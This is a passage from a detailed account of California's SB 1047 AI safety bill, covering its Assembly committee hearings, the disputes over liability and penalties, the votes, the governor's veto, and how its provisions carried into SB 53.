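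Irwin asked whether Congress was working on anything similar, and mentioned their former colleague Jay Obernolte, now a congressman. Wiener had spoken to Obernolte, but said that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had stated a week earlier that he did not expect Congress to pass anything significant on AI. Wiener said he would prefer a uniform federal law, and that if Congress passed one, it could override California's.

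Daylami wanted California to see what federal agencies produced before deciding whether to add to it. Bauer-Kahan asked her which federal rules anyone could enforce. Daylami did not name one, although her 8 May letter had pointed to President Biden's executive order, which required companies to notify the federal government about certain powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Wiener said that the order lacked the force of an act of Congress, and that critics had told him to follow the federal government and then criticized him for borrowing from its order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

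### Regulating mathematics

Assemblymember Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. The weather forecaster answered that AI was linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and that the state should punish harmful uses of it. The forecaster added that there were already laws on fraud, impersonation and cybersecurity. Daylami had made the same argument in legal terms when she called the bill "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself". The Chamber kept to this position in a later policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, where it supported requiring best practices, banning certain applications and punishing bad actors, but not regulating how companies develop models.

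Wiener agreed that AI was linear algebra, but said it produced extremely powerful models and was not someone's ninth-grade homework. Calling a technology mathematics does little to settle whether to regulate it, since one can also describe the design of a bridge or a bomb as mathematics. The important question is whether regulating uses would be enough.

For many ordinary harms, it may well make sense to hold the user responsible rather than the developer. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter, Tsukayama quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, can look just like a normal email. The model that writes it may have no access to what is behind the link, so a developer could prevent such misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. This is a good reason to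 hold the sender responsible, but it is less persuasive for help with a biological weapon, because a developer can at least test whether the model provides dangerous instructions, and punishing the attacker afterwards would not undo mass casualties.

The weather forecaster feared being liable if an arsonist used a forecast to choose a dry day to start a forest fire. This example did not closely match the harms the bill described. A large wildfire can do more than $500 million of damage, but this one would not involve a cyberattack, a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting on its own. It would count only if a court included it under "other grave harms", and even then the forecast might fall under the new exclusion for publicly accessible information.

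### Whether the bill's liability was narrow

Wiener answered most questions about liability by listing what he had refused to put in the bill. Some people had wanted strict liability, which would have made a developer responsible for harm even if it had acted reasonably. Others had wanted a state license or a private right of action, which would have let private parties sue under the bill. Wiener called the bill without these provisions "light touch". The committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, said nobody else had described it to him quite that way.

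Wiener also said several times that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had not done its safety evaluation. The bill imposed neither condition. Under the 5 June text, which LegiPlex reproduces, the Attorney General could sue whenever he found that someone was violating the law. A court could issue an injunction or order a model deleted only if there was harm or an imminent threat, but one injury would have been enough.

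A developer that never sent the Division its safety and security protocol could have faced a civil penalty even if nobody had been hurt. The struck-out wording in LegiScan's *Bill Text* of 3 July confirms that the Privacy Committee had left these rules unchanged.

The committee's staff described the bill more accurately than Wiener did, because they mentioned that the Attorney General could act on an imminent risk. But they also wrote that damages and full-shutdown orders were available only after harm or when there was such a risk. The bill's text applied that condition only to injunctions and similar preventive orders.

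A safety evaluation also did not protect a developer from being sued, although Wiener told Hoover it would. A developer could test a model thoroughly and still break the law by giving it weak safeguards or by releasing it despite an unreasonable risk.

Wiener's broadest claim was that liability under SB 1047 was "dramatically narrower" than under existing tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. He told Patterson that anyone who released a model of any size could already be sued if someone else did something terrible with it, although he admitted that the courts had not settled how such a case would end. Any injured person could bring a tort suit, and the damage did not have to reach $500 million.

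Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those other suits, and Wiener said it would not. The bill made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer would have faced any liability the bill added on top of all its existing liability.

The addition was narrow in that it applied to very few companies and only the Attorney General could bring the main enforcement actions. But it was broader than tort law in one important respect, because the state could seek a penalty under SB 1047 without showing any injury, whereas a tort plaintiff generally has to show an injury that the defendant caused.

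The bill might also have changed ordinary tort suits. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the harm is of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Revanur had told the committee that SB 1047 would "clarify the duty of care for developers by building upon existing tort law". The bill could have helped injured people sue a developer that ignored it, and helped a developer that followed it carefully show that it had acted reasonably. Wiener was right that developers could already be sued, but this did not make the Chamber's concern about more lawsuits unreasonable.

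### Bauer-Kahan and the European comparison

Bauer-Kahan spoke last. She said the committee had wanted a bill that people could understand and follow, which mattered to her as a former regulatory lawyer. She also said nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm. There was probably broad agreement about weapons and mass casualties, but not about the whole definition. In March, Tsukayama had asked who would decide which other threats were of "comparable severity", and that category was still in the bill.

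Bauer-Kahan defended the bill's requirements as similar to what the most responsible companies already did. She called them "reasonable", a weaker claim than Wiener's "light touch".

She then said that the strength of the opposition puzzled her, given the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. She argued that companies would have to go "significantly further" to sell their models in Europe, so it seemed reasonable for California to ask them for risk assessments. Daylami replied that she had not had time to compare the amended bill with the European law, but that people had told her California's bill went further in some respects.

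Both were partly right. The EU's compute threshold was a tenth of California's and had no minimum cost, so it covered more models. The EU also required developers above the threshold to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Bauer-Kahan was wrong, however, to suggest that the Act would require licenses for such models. A company that complied with the Act would have done much of the work needed to comply with SB 1047, but the bill added other duties, including being able to carry out a full shutdown and, from 2028, obtaining a certificate from an accredited auditor.

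### The vote

Patterson's main complaint was that the amendments were a big rewrite and he had not had time to hear from everyone they would affect, including the bill's supporters. The day before, he had seen people outside his office reading the amendments and trying to work out what they did. He praised the committee's analysis and said that Wiener's aim was not "crazy". He thought something had to happen and doubted that Congress would ever act.

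Bauer-Kahan apologized for the schedule. She said her staff had been sending emails late into the night, and that the double referral would give everyone another chance to discuss the bill in the Judiciary Committee.

The first roll call produced five votes in favor. A bill needed six in the eleven-member committee, so Bauer-Kahan left the vote open for absent members, and three more voted for it at the end of the meeting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) gives the final result:

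- **Aye (8):** Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Irwin, Lowenthal, Ortega, Ward, Wicks and Wilson.
- **No (0):** none.
- **Not voting (3):** Patterson, Dixon and Hoover.

The committee's three Republicans did not vote. Not voting had the same practical effect as voting no, since the bill needed a fixed number of ayes, but it let them avoid going on record against it. All three voted no that afternoon on a bill about gift certificates. Patterson had explained his hesitation and said he was not committing to oppose SB 1047. Hoover and Dixon gave no reason.

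## The July vote in Judiciary and the later fate of the amendments

The Assembly Judiciary Committee, chaired by San Jose Democrat Ash Kalra, heard SB 1047 on the morning of 2 July 2024. The committee's agenda lists twelve members, four of whom also sat on the Privacy Committee: Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Dixon and Patterson. The Privacy Committee also met that day, and according to CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan opened by thanking Wiener for being on time. SB 1047 had left her committee two weeks earlier, but the shared date may be another reason some accounts merge the two hearings.

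Wiener accepted the Judiciary Committee's amendments, which concerned whistleblowers, enforcement and wording left over from June. The text changed again in August. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), let employees of covered developers take their concerns to the state Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. It also protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

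### Prison and the perjury clause

In his opening statement, Wiener denied that developers could go to prison if a model did something they had not expected. According to CalMatters, he called this claim a scare tactic. He said the bill had a standard perjury provision, which applied to people who intentionally lied to the government, as on a tax return or driver's license application, not to people who made mistakes.

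He was right about mistakes, since perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false. But his claim that the bill would not send any AI developers to prison was too strong, because a developer who knowingly lied in a certification would have risked two to four years in prison for perjury.

Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, made the opposite mistake. She said the bill made developers swear, under penalty of perjury, that their models "will not lead to certain outcomes". Since the Privacy Committee's amendments, developers instead had to certify that they had complied with the bill. Swearing to this was still uncomfortable, because compliance depended on words like "reasonable". An officer who honestly misjudged the safeguards would not have committed perjury, but one who signed despite private doubts would have been at greater risk.

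The August amendments removed the perjury clause. Under the enrolled bill, a senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement would have to assess the risk that the company's safety and security protocol was inadequate, which seems more useful than a bare assurance that everything was in order.

### The engine analogy

Bennett compared the bill to a law requiring makers of engines above a certain horsepower to certify that nobody could use the engine to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The makers would also be automatically liable for any harm the car did, even if the engine had no defect.

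Wiener replied that the bill did not impose strict liability or require developers to guarantee anything. He also used the analogy to defend the bill, saying that the law holds a pilot responsible for crashing a plane into a building but also requires the plane's manufacturer to follow safety rules.

Bennett was wrong about automatic liability, but her engine analogy works better on the question of control. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not choose what others do with them, just as an engine maker does not choose what car its engine goes into. The Privacy Committee had just confirmed that the original developer was responsible for derivatives. But a few dollars' worth of modification can turn a model, unlike an engine, into a different kind of product, so a model's developer may have more reason than an engine maker to think about misuse in advance.

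Later amendments met some of her concerns. The enrolled bill mostly required developers to take "reasonable care", where earlier versions had required reasonable assurance. It also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause them.

### Whether to rely on promises

The other opposition witness was Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the data company Databricks. His laboratory had helped create Chatbot Arena, a widely used system for comparing language models. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether relying on voluntary commitments worried them when the possible harms were catastrophic, and whether they had signed the commitments themselves. Nobody answered the second question, though a trade association or a professor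 would not have been an obvious signatory.

Stoica said the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund a research institute that would study how models work and publish benchmarks. Companies would then test their models under pressure from the public and their peers, and if they did not, outsiders could run the tests. Lawmakers could make testing compulsory once they understood the risks. He compared this to cars, which he said nobody regulated in 1900. Wiener answered that by the time lawmakers regulated car safety, in the 1960s, a massive number of people had died.

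Stoica's work supports part of his argument, since Google and OpenAI had used Chatbot Arena without a law requiring it. But companies like to advertise that users prefer their models, and they gain much less from publishing a test of how well a model helps with weapons. Outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights and the test finds something serious.

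Stoica also said the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power, but it limited neither. Developers could train models of any size if they took on the bill's duties, although some might have stayed below the thresholds to avoid those duties.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that companies' promises were unreliable. He said that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that many safety staff had left OpenAI. These examples show that a company's priorities can change, but not that either company had broken a promise to test its models. Hendrycks, who had helped build a test of whether models have knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction, told the committee that such technical work was not enough without government policy.

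Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice compared AI to social media. He said that a decade earlier, nobody had asked Facebook whether it had even tried to work out how its algorithms affected society. He also said that people in his organization had been threatened because of their campaign for the bill.

### Penalties and the vote

People from all over the world had contacted Patterson about the bill since the June hearing. He now said that testing the models was not a bad idea, but he found the penalties heavy-handed and feared they would drive investment away from California. He wondered whether the state could simply have companies test their models and report back.

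Wiener replied that the Attorney General had too few staff to sue often and would do so only in extreme cases. He also repeated that a lawsuit required both a violation and a catastrophe. The June text did not require a catastrophe, and neither did the final text the Legislature passed, although it came closer. The final text limited the large penalties, which were based on the cost of a model's training compute, to violations that harmed even one person, damaged property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

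Injunctions no longer required harm or an imminent threat, as they had in the 5 June text. If a company had failed to write a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to write one before anyone was hurt, but could have obtained the large penalty only if the failure posed an imminent threat.

Patterson also asked whether Newsom would support the bill. Wiener said he spoke for himself, not the governor, and pointed out that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century. Patterson recommended overriding one occasionally.

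LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records the result as nine in favor, one against and two absent, without names. The committee had nine Democrats and three Republicans, so most likely every Democrat voted for the bill and one Republican voted against it. All nine Democrats supported it on the Assembly floor in August.

### Stoica's prediction about Chinese models

Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, "within one year we will all use open source models developed overseas", probably in China. He argued that the law would discourage Californians from building open models and that Chinese models were already competitive, with three of the top six open models in Chatbot Arena. He also expected researchers to leave for China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

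The bill never became law, so nobody can test the prediction directly. But Chinese developers did take the lead in open models, and some American companies adopted their work. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen models.

Much of what Stoica feared therefore happened without SB 1047. If Newsom had signed the bill, its opponents would probably have blamed it for the Chinese lead, and they would have been at least partly wrong. California passed a weaker law, SB 53, in 2025, but it mainly requires disclosure and does not prohibit companies from releasing models.

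SB 1047 might still have harmed open models by making the Chinese lead larger or bringing it about sooner. But the one-year deadline was never very plausible. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold. Stoica's argument is stronger for the larger models that came later, since a company would have had to consider how others might use them before publishing the weights.

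### Appropriations, the floor and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and passed it 11–3 with amendments on 15 August. The Assembly amended it once more on 22 August, then passed it 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate, where only one member had voted against the bill in May, agreed to the changes the next day by 30–9.

FastDemocracy's list of the 48 Assembly members who voted yes does not include Irwin and Ortega, two of the eight who had supported the bill in the Privacy Committee. The total was six short of the 54 votes the Assembly would have needed to override a veto.

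Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any law to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

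### What became of the Privacy Committee's changes

SB 53 went through the same committee, which Bauer-Kahan still chaired. Committee staff analyzed the bill in July 2025 and again in September, after further amendments. The table compares the committee's version of SB 1047 with the enrolled bill and with SB 53 as it stood in September.

| | Committee's version, June 2024 | Enrolled SB 1047 | SB 53 |
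|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no Division | No board; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
| Compute threshold | Division updates it yearly from 2027 | Government Operations Agency updates it, with the board's approval | Fixed at 10^26; Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |
| Audits | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate | None |
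| Full shutdown | Only derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | No requirement |
| CalCompute | In the Department of Technology, with a promise to move it | Consortium plans it, within the University of California if possible | Same plan, due by January 2027 |

The enrolled bill added specialists the committee had left off the board, including experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The rule was sensible, but it made the AI industry's seat hard to fill, because the member could not own shares in any of the companies the bill was mainly about.

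SB 1047 kept the committee's idea of an adjustable threshold, but SB 53 eventually dropped it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would still have let the Attorney General change which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in its September analysis that later amendments had removed this power, so only the Legislature can now change the threshold.

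SB 53 also replaced the minimum training cost of $100 million with a revenue test. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, but most of them apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a dangerous model could have gone unregulated just because computing had become cheaper. SB 53 avoids this problem, but it lets a company with little revenue and rich investors train an enormous model with much lighter duties.

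In July 2024, Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that models large enough for his bill did not exist yet "but will soon". They did by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used several times 10^26 operations to train it.

The shutdown requirement shrank in stages. The Privacy Committee's amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 would only have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. By September, the bill no longer required this disclosure.

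CalCompute fared better, but both SB 1047 and SB 53 provided for a plan rather than a working cluster, and made the plan depend on money from a later budget.

The exclusion for public information improved with each version. The committee's wording in June 2024 might have protected a developer whose model gathered scattered public papers into usable instructions for a weapon. The enrolled SB 1047 excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found from a source other than a covered model. SB 53 requires that the information already be public "in a substantially similar form". Scattered papers are not very similar to finished instructions, so the developer would now have a much weaker defense.

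One August amendment probably had an effect that lawmakers did not intend. They added a minimum cost of $10 million to the definition of a new covered model made by fine-tuning, so that people who spent less would not become developers. But they put the same minimum into the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Read literally, the enrolled bill did not count a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as a derivative unless it had also been combined with other software. The original developer would then have had no duties for such a copy, though the committee had meant to make the developer responsible for it. A court might have treated this as a drafting error, especially since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally.

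### Patterson's idea and the second attempt at audits

SB 53 is close to what Patterson had suggested at the July hearing. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The maximum penalty is $1 million, while a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost $10 million or more. In September 2025, the committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", a description that fits it better than it fit SB 1047.

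The Privacy Committee had passed SB 53 by 10–0 in July. Dixon, who had not voted on SB 1047 in June 2024, voted for SB 53, according to the committee's roll call. Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, a softer position than its outright opposition to SB 1047.

In July 2025, the committee tried again to require independent audits. Its amendments would have made large developers hire an auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own protocols. Staff chose 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The requirement was gone by September, along with several others that opponents had objected to.
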